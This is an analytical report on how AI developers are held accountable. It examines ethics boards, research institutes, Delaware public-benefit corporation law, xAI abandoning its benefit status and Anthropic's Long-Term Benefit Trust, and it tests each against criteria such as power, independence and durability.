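# Company-Funded Policy Institutes and Public-Benefit Corporate Structures as Checks on AI Developers

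## What counts as accountability, and six questions to test it

Several companies that build the most capable AI systems say they serve a purpose beyond profit, and some have written that purpose into their legal structure. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is a public-benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit that directors must balance against stockholders' returns. A trust has the right to choose a majority of Anthropic's directors. OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, runs its business through a PBC controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. Google and Meta have set up outside boards to advise on or overrule some of their decisions, and several developers pay for research into the effects of their technology.

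When a company creates a body to hold it to a public purpose, how can an outsider tell whether that body binds the company? The question became more pressing in November 2026, when Anthropic's shares began trading publicly. In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) asked who can say no when commercial pressure conflicts with the stated mission. Announcements are little help, since a body with no authority can have the same mission statement as one with real authority, and equally distinguished members. The difference lies in charters, share terms and trust agreements, and in what happened on the few occasions when purpose and profit conflicted. Companies have to publish rather little about either. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that this makes it very hard to know how well a company is governed.

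### Who controls a company

Stockholders own a company's shares and elect its board of directors. The board appoints the chief executive and other officers, who hire everyone else and run the business. Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty of loyalty and care, to those they serve. Stockholders can sue directors who breach this duty because they have standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim before a court. A customer or a member of the public generally has no standing to sue directors for neglecting the company's purpose, however much that neglect hurt them.

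When Anthropic announced its trust, it set out these basics and concluded that every mechanism of accountability in company law pushes directors towards stockholders' financial interests, because only stockholders can elect, remove and sue directors, and directors often receive part of their pay in shares. Anthropic was promoting a remedy, but its description is conventional. *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* (Cihon, Schuett and Baum, 2021) lists much the same mechanisms, and adds that stockholders can raise concerns at annual meetings, pass resolutions that usually do not bind management, or sell their shares.

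A company can issue several classes of shares, so that one class has many votes per share, another has none, and a third carries the right to elect particular directors. Cihon and colleagues point out that the founders of Alphabet, Google's parent company, kept a majority of the votes without owning a majority of the shares. When Alphabet investors proposed a board committee on societal risk, the proposal failed, in part because the founders did not support it. A special class of shares can therefore entrench founders or let people with no financial stake choose directors, and Anthropic's structure does both.

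A nonprofit has no stockholders, and nobody may take its surplus as profit. Its directors often choose their own successors. The outsider with standing to sue is usually the attorney general, a US state's chief legal officer, who also enforces the purposes of charities. In an ordinary trust, trustees hold property for the benefit of others, who can take the trustees to court. A purpose trust serves a stated purpose and has no beneficiaries to sue, so its terms or a statute must specify who can. The legal form alone does little to establish accountability. For example, Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on disputes about content on Facebook and Instagram, is supported by a purpose trust, but Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) note in *How to design an AI ethics board* that Meta both funds that trust and appoints its trustees.

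AI developers have used these parts to build three devices. A charter that names a public benefit changes what directors may take into account. Anthropic says that PBC status lets directors weigh the public interest but does not make them answerable to anyone besides stockholders. A body that chooses directors changes whom those directors have to satisfy to keep their seats. A research institute changes what the company and the public know, but it cannot constrain directors unless someone with power acts on its findings. Companies also appoint ethics boards, which range from committees that only advise to boards whose rulings the company has agreed to follow.

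### Accountability as a relation

Companies, like most people, use the word "accountability" loosely. In 2007 Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, complained that the concept had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, he proposed a narrower meaning, a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about European Union institutions, but his definition is not limited to public bodies. The scheme is still standard, and *An Interactionist View of Accountability* divides the relation into the same steps of answering, judging and bearing consequences.

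The definition excludes several things that companies call accountability. Publishing information is not enough, because a report on a website does not give any particular forum the right to press the company for more. Consulting the public on plans is not enough either, because the company gathers views before it decides and owes nobody a justification afterwards. Bovens considers both useful, and treats openness as a precondition of accountability, but distinguishes them from accountability itself.

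Bovens is more lenient about consequences, which can include fines, court orders, a veto over the actor's decisions, or career damage from bad publicity. The forum does not have to impose them itself. An ombudsman or public auditor, for example, typically exposes a failure and leaves parliament to act. The definition requires that consequences be possible, even if no one ever imposes them.

Much of the argument about AI companies depends on how broadly consequences are defined. If embarrassment counts, a well-known advisory council with no legal powers might still hold a company to account, but if only legal force counts, hardly any body that a developer has created would qualify. Bovens is stricter about obligation. The actor must not be free to give whatever account it pleases, or none. This condition poses a problem for a body that the company designed, because the company wrote the obligation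 and may have kept the right to change it.

### Ethics washing, and what can be said for publicity

Critics call it ethics washing when a body fails the test. Harcourt (2026), in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, describes this as appearing to take a worry about AI seriously and then disposing of it with "a meaningless kitemark" (a British seal of product quality). Harcourt compares it to a clean bill of health from a dishonest doctor. Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, accuses technology companies of using the language of ethics to support self-regulation and keep governments from intervening.

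*How Can We Know if You are Serious?* (Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade, 2025) focuses on symbolic ethics offices, which advertise an ethical purpose without changing what the organisation does. Such an office provides "reputational cover", meaning that it earns the company trust without limiting what the company can do. This charge does not require proof of dishonesty, which is hard to obtain, and the office's staff may be sincere and their advice may be good. Because outsiders cannot observe motives, Biddle and colleagues judge by behaviour. They test an office's power by asking whether closing it would seriously disrupt the company's work.

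Defenders of voluntary arrangements have a serious reply, drawn from the study of how states make credible promises. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied it to AI in a 2023 brief for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They distinguish four kinds of costly signal, meaning a statement or action that will harm the sender politically, reputationally or financially if it backs down. A government or company can tie its hands by committing itself before an audience. It can sink costs at the outset, for example by building testing facilities. It can take on instalment costs, which fall due later, such as continuing verification. Or it can accept reducible costs, which it pays up front and may recover over time, such as investment in models whose workings people can interpret. On this view, a public promise can discipline a company even when no court can, provided that the company would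 suffer for breaking it.

A board without legal powers can still press a company, according to Schuett and colleagues, by publishing its advice, resigning, or prompting employees to leave and stockholders to protest. Cihon and colleagues collected cases of such pressure, which had mixed results. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to classify military drone video, and Google later withdrew from it. The company also ended a censored search engine for China after more than 1,000 employees objected. But hundreds of Amazon employees failed in the same year to stop sales of facial recognition to the police, and about 6,000 failed to stop the company's AI work for oil extraction. The number of signatures did not decide the outcome in these cases, and Cihon and colleagues attribute much of workers' influence to a shortage of people with the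 right skills. This check therefore weakens if employers can easily find replacements.

More recent assessments are less positive about promises that rest on reputation alone. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined eight commitments that 16 companies had made to the US government, beginning in 2023. They broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched what the companies had published up to the end of 2024 for evidence that each company had met them. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained system, 11 of the 16 scored zero. A zero may mean that a company kept quiet for security reasons, so the scores are a better measure of disclosure than of conduct. They still count against the commitments as a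 form of accountability. The White House had created no mechanism to monitor the commitments and no penalty for ignoring them, and Wang and colleagues could not establish whether the commitments had changed what companies did.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, asks experts to grade AI companies. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, gave nine companies grades for governance and accountability that ranged from B to F, and four failed. None failed on information sharing. This is roughly what we would expect from Bovens's distinction, with companies more willing to publish information than to answer to anyone. The grades should carry somewhat less weight because they are expert opinion collected by an organisation with strong views.

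A change in the companies' promises is harder to discount. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the index's reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their systems crossed specified danger thresholds. Those commitments were attempts at what the CSET brief calls tying hands, and the visible consequence of loosening them was criticism. Anthropic still ranked first, with a C+ overall. A company may have had a good reason to revise a pledge, and publicity may have prevented worse retreats. Even so, a promise is weak evidence of constraint if the company can revise it alone and face only brief bad press. Bietti warns against the opposite mistake, "ethics bashing", which trivialises ethics because companies have abused the word. The sensible course is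 to examine how a given body is built, leaving open whether it works through law or through reputation.

### The six questions

Six questions cover most of what an outsider would want to know about such a body. They concern its power, independence, information, outside enforcement, durability and use.

Can the body stop a decision? It can if it has a written right, which it can use without management's consent, to block or reverse a specified kind of decision, such as the release of a model, or to remove the people who made it. According to Schuett and colleagues, a company can agree by contract to follow an outside board's rulings, but the board cannot physically make it comply, and the most the company faces legally is liability for breach of contract. They add that a board made up of employees can hardly bind the company at all. In 2023, the only ethics board they found with binding powers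 was Meta's Oversight Board, and those powers covered content moderation. Trustees who can choose directors have indirect power. They cannot halt next week's launch, but they may be able to replace the directors who allowed it.

Independence depends on who appoints, pays and removes the members. The company almost always picks the first group, so a body passes this test if management has no say over later appointments and cannot cut off the money or dismiss members for how they decide. Schuett and colleagues recommend that a board choose its own later members and that removal require both a special majority and a special reason, such as a breach of the board's code of conduct. They also prefer funding paid through a trust several years in advance, as Meta's is, because a company that pays directly can use the next payment as leverage. Overlapping seats are a related worry, since many of the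 OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business they oversee. Aprill remarked to Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Whatever the appointment rules, independence also depends on the people chosen. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law program at the University of Texas, called the selection of Anthropic's trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

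A body with a veto needs good information to use it well. The test of information is whether members learn what they need without management selecting it for them. Schuett and colleagues note that a company can mislead its own board, deliberately or not, by withholding facts, overemphasising convenient ones, sending papers late, or burying the important page in a long document. To pass the test, members need a right to see documents and question staff, money to hire their own experts, and preferably a channel through which employees can report problems to them. The need for information can conflict with independence, because insiders hear things informally that outsiders never learn, but outsiders can say things that might prevent an insider from being promoted. Schuett and colleagues see no single best source of information and advise boards to check several against each other.

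The test for outside enforcement is whether anyone beyond the company and the body can compel action, such as an attorney general, a regulator, or a party to a contract who has standing to sue. This matters when the company ignores the body and when the body neglects its own job. The second case gets less attention than it should. Trustees or committee members with large powers are themselves actors who ought to answer to a forum. Schuett and colleagues raise this problem and float the idea of a central organisation to oversee the various ethics boards, but they don't develop it. Stockholders do have standing to sue directors, and Cihon and colleagues observe that settlements of these lawsuits often improve how companies are run. But stockholders who sue to protect their financial returns can't be relied on to defend a purpose that may reduce those returns.

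Durability depends on who can amend the body's powers or abolish it. A body is durable if nobody with a commercial interest in weakening it can do so alone, because the change needs the body's own consent or the approval of a court or public authority. Management or the directors can disband an internal committee whenever they like. Outside boards can also disappear quickly, as when Google shut down an advisory council about a week after announcing it. A company may reasonably answer that permanence has drawbacks. Anthropic called its trust an experiment, argued that designers rarely get such a thing right at the first attempt, and kept a route by which large enough majorities of stockholders can change the trust without the trustees' agreement. The argument is fair, but the trust still fails this test, because stockholders who are simply tired of the constraint could use the same route.

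The last question is about use. Has the body ever acted against the company's commercial interest, and did the action hold? To answer yes, there must be a record of a decision that lost the company money, time or a customer and was still in force some time later. Axon, which sells Tasers and other equipment to police forces, had an AI ethics board that could only advise. The board advised against selling facial recognition to law enforcement, and management followed the advice, as Cihon and colleagues report. In 2022 the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board, and nine of the eleven members resigned. Axon later appointed a new council with the narrower task of giving feedback on a limited number of products. The original board had influence only as long as management chose to listen, so its success on facial recognition is evidence of use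 but not of power.

### Applying the questions to research bodies

Most of the questions need adapting for a research institute, because it has no decision to veto. The question about power becomes whether the researchers can publish a finding that the company dislikes, when they choose and without its approval. The question about information becomes whether they have access to data, including usage records and unreleased models that nobody outside the company can study. Independence and durability depend on how secure the researchers' posts and funding are. A researcher on a renewable one-year contract, in a unit that depends on an annual grant from the company, is in a weaker position than one with a permanent university post and funding already received. Enforcement from outside depends on whether an employment contract or a grant agreement gives the researcher a claim that a court would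 hear.

The most revealing test for these bodies, too, is whether they have used their independence to publish a result that damaged the funder, and whether the people who wrote it kept their jobs. Google dismissed Timnit Gebru, who co-led its Ethical AI team, after a disagreement over publishing a paper critical of the company's work on large language models. Cihon and colleagues cite the case as an extreme example of what management can do to workers who push back.

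Funding can also influence research without anyone suppressing a result. Daily Nous' *When There's no Fun in Funding*, a guest post on a website for philosophers, borrows the term "funding bias" from biomedicine, where it describes findings that match what funders want. In technology ethics, the bias may affect which questions researchers choose. Researchers with company money might study how to make self-driving cars accountable and never ask whether anyone needs the cars. An institute with complete freedom to publish could still have this bias, so it matters who sets the research agenda as well as who approves the papers.

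### An invented case

Suppose an AI developer called Alder has created an advisory council of nine well-known academics and a release committee of three people with the right, under company policy, to block any new model. Journalists naturally treat the committee as the serious body.

| Question | Advisory council | Release committee |
|---|---|---|
| Power | None; it makes recommendations | Can block any release |
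| Independence | Members choose their successors; a fund paid up for five years covers their fees | Chief executive appoints members for one-year terms |
| Information | Management's briefings, and whatever employees tell members | A summary written by the team that wants to release |
| Outside enforcement | None | None |
| Durability | Contract runs for five years | Directors can dissolve it by majority vote |
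| Use | One public objection, after which Alder delayed a product by a month | No veto in three years |

Alder now wants to release a model in March, ahead of a rival. Internal tests find that the model can help an intruder break into corporate networks, and the engineers think a fix would take ten weeks. In its summary, the release team describes the risk as within acceptable limits. The committee reads the summary, has no reason to doubt it, and approves the release. Meanwhile, an engineer mentions the test results to a member of the council, which writes to the chief executive and then publishes the letter. Two large customers ask for an explanation. Alder may or may not delay the launch, but the only pressure on it so far has come from the council, which has no veto.

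Changing the answers one at a time changes the outcome. If the committee had direct access to the test results, it would at least know what it was approving. Whether it then used the veto would depend on how much its members minded losing their seats at the end of the year, when the chief executive decides on renewals. If they also had secure terms and blocked the release, the directors could still dissolve the committee and ship the model days later. The veto would hold against a determined management only if the directors lacked that option or someone outside Alder could go to court to stop them. Five yeses may therefore provide little accountability if the sixth answer is no. The council, by contrast, gets its influence from being able to speak freely and from an audience that cares, and it would lose that influence if customers stopped asking.

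### A power that nobody has used

Alder's committee has issued no veto in three years. There are at least three possible explanations, and outsiders cannot tell them apart. Managers may know that the committee would refuse a dangerous release, and so never propose one. The committee may be timid or badly informed. Or no proposal may have deserved a veto.

Waiting does not necessarily help an observer tell a strong committee from a weak one that would never object, because the more the threat of a veto deters managers, the less the observer can infer from the absence of vetoes. Suppose the observer starts at even odds between the two. If a strong committee had a 40% chance of issuing a visible veto in any given year, independently of other years, the chance of no visible veto in five years would be 0.6⁵, or about 8%. After five years without one, the observer should put the odds at roughly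 thirteen to one that the committee is weak. But suppose that managers anticipate objections and quietly drop their riskier plans, so that the yearly chance of a visible veto is only 5%. A strong committee would then have about a 77% chance of issuing no visible veto in five years, and the odds that the committee is weak would rise only to about 1.3 to one.

Ordinary company law gives some reason to take deterrence seriously. Stockholders seldom try to replace directors, because such contests are expensive. Cihon and colleagues cite a count of 205 campaigns by activist investors in 2019, which won 76 board seats in total. Yet managers often respond to what investors want, and even resolutions that fail can change a company's behaviour. However, the comparison makes trusts and safety committees at AI companies look stronger than they are. Stockholders have money at stake and long practice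 in using their rights, and executives have all seen board fights. The newer bodies have no such history to make their threats credible.

Events short of a veto provide better evidence. Dated minutes would show whether a company changed or withdrew plans after the body asked about them. If the body did not respond to an open conflict between safety and revenue, that counts against it, and more heavily if its members had the relevant facts. Resignations can also be informative, as they were at Axon. Bovens's point that possible sanctions suffice does not settle this, because it is unclear whether a sanction is really possible.

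A power can prove weaker than it looked even after a body has used it. OpenAI's board had clear authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so on November 17, 2023. Four days later, after a revolt by employees and pressure from investors, Altman was back and most of the directors responsible were leaving the board.

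## The public-benefit charter in Delaware law, and how xAI dropped it

A public-benefit charter is a weaker check than the power OpenAI's board used in 2023. The directors stay in charge but must weigh more things when they make decisions. The charter creates no new body and gives nobody a veto. Anthropic and OpenAI Group, the business that the OpenAI Foundation oversees, are both Delaware companies, so the charter's value as a check depends on that state's statute. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* sets out the rules for the form in sections 361 to 368 of the General Corporation Law.

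### What the statute asks of directors

Section 361 applies the rest of Delaware's company law to PBCs, except where the PBC sections add to it or differ from it. The main addition is that the charter must name at least one specific public benefit. A public benefit can be any positive effect, or reduction of a negative effect, on some category of people, entities, communities or interests, other than stockholders in their role as stockholders.

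Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its share sale, names the company's public benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, "for the long-term benefit of humanity". This is a poor standard for judging a board's decisions, because the board could cite it to justify holding back a model whose risks nobody understands, or releasing the same model quickly so that a less careful rival does not take the lead.

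Section 365(a) then requires directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the named benefit. For an AI developer, the people affected might include users, workers whose jobs change, and people who live beside a data center. The statute doesn't rank or weight the three considerations. If a ten-week delay would cost $300 million and make break-ins at other companies less likely, directors have to consider both facts, but they decide how much each one counts. OpenAI's arrangement is stricter on this point, because its directors must consider only the mission when deciding safety and security questions.

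Section 365(b) gives directors broad protection from being second-guessed about how they balance these interests. A balancing decision satisfies a director's fiduciary duties if the director was informed, had no personal interest in the outcome, and did not choose something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The last condition is close to asking whether the decision was irrational. The provision resembles the business judgment rule, the presumption under which Delaware courts generally leave directors' decisions alone, but the legislature wrote this deference into the duty itself.

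Section 365(c) gives directors further protection. Owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in a balancing decision, unless it would also do so at an ordinary company. This matters at AI developers, where a director's shares may be very valuable. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a failure to balance by a director without a conflict also does not count as disloyalty or bad faith under two other sections, which allow a company to shield its directors from damages and to pay their legal costs. Most large companies' charters shield directors from damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith, so directors who balance badly without a conflict will normally pay no damages.

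The charter gives no rights to the people it is supposed to benefit. Under Section 365(b), directors owe no duty to anyone on account of that person's interest in the public benefit. Anthropic's charter refers to humanity, but people who own no shares cannot enforce it. Someone injured by a model may still have an ordinary claim, perhaps for negligence, as they would against any company.

At least every two years, a PBC must also send its stockholders a statement of how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of those it affects. The statement must set out objectives, standards for measuring progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of success. The board chooses the objectives and standards, so the company is assessing itself against its own criteria. Delaware does not require publication or an outside check, though a charter or bylaws may add either. Ebrahim,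 a management professor at Tufts University and a critic of OpenAI's restructuring, describes the report as annual and public. Delaware's rule is looser, which if anything strengthens Ebrahim's complaint that the board decides both how to weigh the interests and what to report. The lack of a publication requirement matters less at a listed company, because a statement sent to many thousands of stockholders will soon become public.

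### How a company leaves the form

It used to be harder to become a PBC or stop being one. Under the law the Delaware General Assembly passed in 2013, a company needed a vote of two-thirds of its outstanding stock to drop its public benefit. Becoming a PBC at first took 90%, and stockholders who objected had appraisal rights, which let them ask a court to set a fair price for their shares and make the company pay it. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) still had a section on special votes and appraisal, section 363.

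Amendments in 2020 removed all of this. Section 363 now bars merging a nonprofit without stock into a PBC. A company can stop being a PBC through an ordinary charter amendment, which the directors propose and the holders of a majority of the outstanding voting stock approve. A merger into a conventional company can have the same effect. Blocking the change now takes half the votes, up from slightly more than a third under the old rule. Anthropic's Founder LLC has 50.1% of general stockholder votes, so it could supply the required majority alone once the directors proposed the change, unless the charter requires a larger one.

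The amendments had some justification, because a company may refuse to try a form that it cannot easily abandon, and most listed companies could not win the vote previously required to adopt this one. But a company's purpose is now about as easy to change as its name, since the directors and a majority of the votes can change either.

### Who can sue, and what it costs

Only stockholders who own enough shares can enforce the balancing duty. Section 367 requires plaintiffs to own, alone or together, at least 2% of the outstanding shares or, if the company is listed on a national exchange, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth of shares on the day they sue. Delaware sets no minimum holding for an ordinary derivative suit, in which a stockholder sues on the company's behalf, according to a casebook on H2O, an online platform for law teaching. Someone with a single share can therefore bring such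 a suit accusing directors of self-dealing. Because section 367 covers every type of action to enforce the balancing duty, on its face it also shuts out a public official who owns no stock.

For a listed company, the threshold is therefore 2% of the company's value or $2 million, whichever is smaller. The $2 million figure applies to any listed company worth more than $100 million.

Anthropic is far above it. Anthropic (2026) confirmed on November 20 that it had sold its shares at $83 and that the underwriters, the banks handling the sale, had taken up their whole option to buy more. At that price, $2 million buys 24,097 shares. From the final prospectus, Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Adding it Up*, put the number of shares outstanding in that case at 13,366,642,276. Two percent is about 267 million shares, worth $22.2 billion. (Figures nearer $30 billion come from counting shares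 that Anthropic has yet to issue, such as those owed under stock options. The statute refers to outstanding shares.)

The alternative threshold makes the stake needed to sue roughly 11,000 times smaller. Together, 241 people with 100 shares each could qualify. So could a mid-sized charitable foundation, by investing $2 million in shares that it could later sell. Without this threshold, only a few very large investors could sue. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%. Both do a great deal of business with the company. Even Nvidia, which invested $10 billion alongside the share sale, received only 0.91%.

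Stockholders in a private PBC have no such alternative. OpenAI was privately held and valued at more than $500 billion in early 2026, according to Ebrahim, so a balancing suit would have required a stake worth over $10 billion. Selling shares to the public therefore makes it easier for a company's stockholders to bring this kind of suit.

### Why an inexpensive suit may still achieve little

Suppose that Alder, the invented developer whose new model can help an intruder break into corporate networks, is a listed Delaware PBC. Its directors approve the March release, and a pension fund that owns $2 million of Alder's stock sues them for failing to balance competing interests.

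The fund must first satisfy the usual conditions for a derivative suit, which section 367 leaves in place. For example, it must have owned stock at the time of the decision, and it must normally either ask the board to bring the case or explain why asking would be pointless. It must then overcome section 365(b). The fund might argue that the directors were uninformed because they saw only a summary that understated the danger. But Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on what their officers tell them, so the misleading summary may help the defense. The fund might also point out that every director holds Alder stock, but owning stock does not by itself count as a conflict. Its remaining argument is that nobody of sound judgment would have approved the release. The directors will reply that a careful company has to keep up with its rivals to have any influence over how the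 technology develops. A judge who found this unconvincing could still accept that sensible people believe it.

The suit might also produce no damages. Damages in a derivative suit go to the company to compensate for its loss, and Alder may have no loss if the release was profitable and the victims were other firms. Lawyers who take stockholder cases for a share of the winnings would then have little reason to take this one. The fund could ask the court to order the model withdrawn, but the model would probably have been in use for months before the court ruled.

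The right to sue still has some value. If the case survives an early motion to dismiss, the fund can demand documents and question witnesses, and the evidence may embarrass the company. That prospect gives directors a reason to ask for the full test results and to record why they went ahead. This is useful, but it mainly improves the paperwork, since a board that has read everything and documented its reasons can still release the model.

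More than a decade after the form began, Delaware's courts appear never to have decided on the merits whether a board struck a proper balance. The account above is therefore an interpretation of the statute, and a judge might be less forgiving in an extreme case.

### xAI's fourteen months

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the developer of the Grok chatbot, gave up its public-benefit status before anyone could test it. The company was formed in Nevada on March 9, 2023, according to SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), a record from that state's online business registry, so Delaware's rules never applied to it. The Decoder reported that xAI had taken the form of a benefit corporation, Nevada's equivalent of a PBC, with the aim of a "material positive impact on society and the environment". On The Decoder's account, Nevada law required the company to have an outsider assess its compliance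 every year and to publish a report. Both requirements are stricter than Delaware's.

xAI ended its public-benefit status in May 2024, while Musk was in a legal fight with OpenAI, which he accused of betraying its founding purpose. The change was on file with the Nevada secretary of state, but xAI did not publicize it, and journalists kept describing the company as a public-benefit corporation. A year later, Fortune (2025) still listed it with Anthropic among the AI companies that had chosen the form. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* recounts that the public found out in August 2025, when CNBC reported on the Nevada records.

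It is unclear whether xAI ever published a benefit report. Its public-benefit status lasted barely long enough for one annual reporting cycle. If anyone had been expecting a report, its absence might have served as a warning.

xAI later combined with X, Musk's social network, in March 2025, and SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired the business in February 2026. A public-benefit duty might have mattered in both decisions. Joining an AI developer to a social network affects the people whose posts train the models, and a sale to a rocket company places the developer under directors with other priorities. xAI may have left the public-benefit form only to avoid the cost of the reports, but whatever its motive, its directors no longer had that duty when either deal arose.

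The public-benefit form did not last at xAI, and there was no visible struggle over dropping it. Nevada's tougher reporting rules made no difference, because they apply to a company only while it keeps the form. It is less certain how far this applies to Anthropic. A private company with a few like-minded owners can collect the votes in an afternoon. A listed company has to disclose a charter amendment publicly and hold a vote, so it could hardly drop the form unnoticed. It would face the damage to its reputation that xAI escaped for more than a year. Customers and employees could object, and although none of this would legally prevent the change, the company might decide that dropping the label was not worth the trouble.

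### The record of other PBCs

In *An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (2015), the law professor J. Haskell Murray looked for the reports that state laws required from early benefit corporations and found that fewer than one in ten had complied. Most of those companies were small and new, and some owners may not have known about the duty. A company with Anthropic's lawyers is unlikely to overlook it, but the finding suggests that a reporting duty is easy to ignore when no official enforces it. Outsiders cannot readily repeat this search for private companies in Delaware, because the statements go only to stockholders.

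Dorff, Hicks and Solomon found in *The Future or Fancy?* (2021) that mainstream venture capital firms had been willing to back PBCs. Defenders can take this as proof that a public purpose is compatible with outside capital, but investors might equally have backed PBCs because they had read the statute and concluded that it would seldom cost them anything.

Few PBCs are publicly listed, and ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press story, notes that the rest are much smaller than Anthropic and OpenAI. Its examples are the glasses seller Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade, and the software maker Veeva Systems. Veeva went public in 2013 as a conventional company and became a PBC in 2021, soon after Delaware lowered the stockholder vote required to convert, so existing stockholders will sometimes choose the form.

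These companies show that a PBC can be publicly traded. They are weaker evidence on whether the form restrains anyone, because their purposes fit their businesses so closely. Veeva's purpose includes making its customers' industries more productive, which is what its customers pay for. Lemonade gives part of its leftover premiums to charities that its policyholders pick, and advertises that it does. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test comes when the public benefit becomes costly. None of the three companies has become known for giving up a large profit because of its charter. An AI developer could face that choice with every major release while also asking investors for patience as it burns through billions of dollars, which is what The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about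 its unique structure?* (2026) expects Anthropic to do.

### Permission to refuse

Defenders of the form think its critics misunderstand its purpose, which is to free directors who want to do right, even if courts don't force the others to. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, illustrated this to the Associated Press with Musk's takeover of Twitter in 2022. Musk's offer was so far above what the directors' advisers thought the company was worth that, in Gadinis's view, refusing it would have breached their fiduciary duties, even if they had believed Musk was the wrong person to police a public square. A public-benefit charter would have let them weigh the effect on public debate as well as the price.

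Delaware's case law gives this argument some support. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), the Court of Chancery struck down a takeover defense at Craigslist, the classified-advertising site. The two men who controlled the company had adopted it partly to protect the site's community spirit from eBay, a minority stockholder. The court said that people who choose a for-profit company have to accept the duties that come with it. A PBC's directors could have openly cited community spirit as a reason for the defense.

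The extra room is narrower than the Twitter example suggests, however, because ordinary boards can also reject bids. In 2011 the same court let the directors of Airgas, a supplier of industrial gases, keep a defense against a bidder because they sincerely thought the price too low. A PBC's board can also turn down a price that it admits is high. Similarly, a conventional board can nearly always defend caution about a profitable product as good for the company's reputation in the long run, and it needs the public-benefit charter only when it can't honestly say so. Such cases may be rare, but they are the ones in which profit and safety actually conflict, so the charter is most useful when the stakes are highest.

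A public-benefit charter permits directors to refuse a sale but doesn't require them to. Twitter's directors could still have accepted Musk's offer under such a charter, and courts would have deferred to that decision as they would have to a refusal. If the directors had refused, stockholders who disagreed could have elected new ones who would accept.

Critics start from the fact that the form widens directors' discretion but adds almost nobody who can question how they use it. The Associated Press reports that stockholders tend to dislike it because it shifts power from them to the board. Directors with several goals can excuse a poor result on one by pointing to another, so they may become less accountable to investors without becoming more accountable to the public. Directors can also abuse their discretion without acting in bad faith. Kreps describes a Silicon Valley bubble whose members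 sincerely think that their work is good for humanity, and directors who believe this will find that nearly any release passes the balancing test. Kreps also asks whether Anthropic and OpenAI will rethink some of their guardrails as they compete with Chinese models that have fewer. If they did, the statute would do little to stop them, because they could describe staying competitive as serving the mission.

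The critics are more persuasive about accountability, but the defenders are right that the form has a use. In Bovens's terms, a PBC's directors must give an account to stockholders but face only weak consequences. Gadinis, a Berkeley Law professor, also considers the charter insufficient, and argued in *Fortune* in 2026 that Anthropic's mission "needs machinery". Because such a charter leaves so much to the directors' judgment, who picks them is especially important, and Anthropic has tried to redesign how they are chosen.

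## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust: design and appointments

Anthropic has given the Long-Term Benefit Trust the right to choose most of the company's directors. The trust has up to five members, who own no shares in Anthropic. An early version, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, appeared in the company's investment documents in 2021. Outside lawyers and academics then helped Anthropic look for weaknesses in the design, and the company announced the trust in September 2023.

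### What the founders thought a charter could not do

The founders' argument starts from externalities, the costs and benefits that a transaction creates for people who never agreed to it, such as pollution from a factory. Anthropic explained in its announcement that customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over prices and terms, but the general public has no contract to bargain over. The larger a company's externalities, the less the founders expected ordinary corporate governance to protect the public. They thought that AI's externalities might be larger than any before, including security risks, economic disruption and threats to humanity as a whole, along with enormous benefits to health. Laws and social norms restrain other industries with large externalities, but AI was advancing too quickly for either to have caught up.

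The charter only permits directors to weigh such effects. The trust was supposed to give them a personal reason to do so, because directors who wanted to keep their seats would have to satisfy trustees with no financial stake. Anthropic described this as creating "a different kind of stockholder".

Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who drafted the arrangement, put more weight on its compatibility with profit. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, they wrote in October 2023 that the founders saw safety and commercial success as complementary, since Anthropic could lead on safety only if it also led in technology and sales. This belief helps explain why Anthropic did not expect trustees to intervene in daily decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. It had extreme events in mind, and wanted executives to have good reason to check future models for catastrophic risks, or to secure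 them against foreign governments, even if a rival reached the market first.

Treating the problem as one of externalities is standard economics, but the trust is an unusual remedy. Governments normally deal with externalities through taxes, regulation or liability, which all act on a company from outside. The trust instead places people within the company's own structure to represent the public, and the public has no say in choosing them.

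### One share and four seats

The Trust is a purpose trust under Delaware law. Its trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic responsibly strikes the balance that the PBC statute requires of directors. This test is as vague for trustees as it is for directors. Because the balance includes stockholders' returns, a trustee who ignored them altogether to advance safety would be departing from the trust's purpose.

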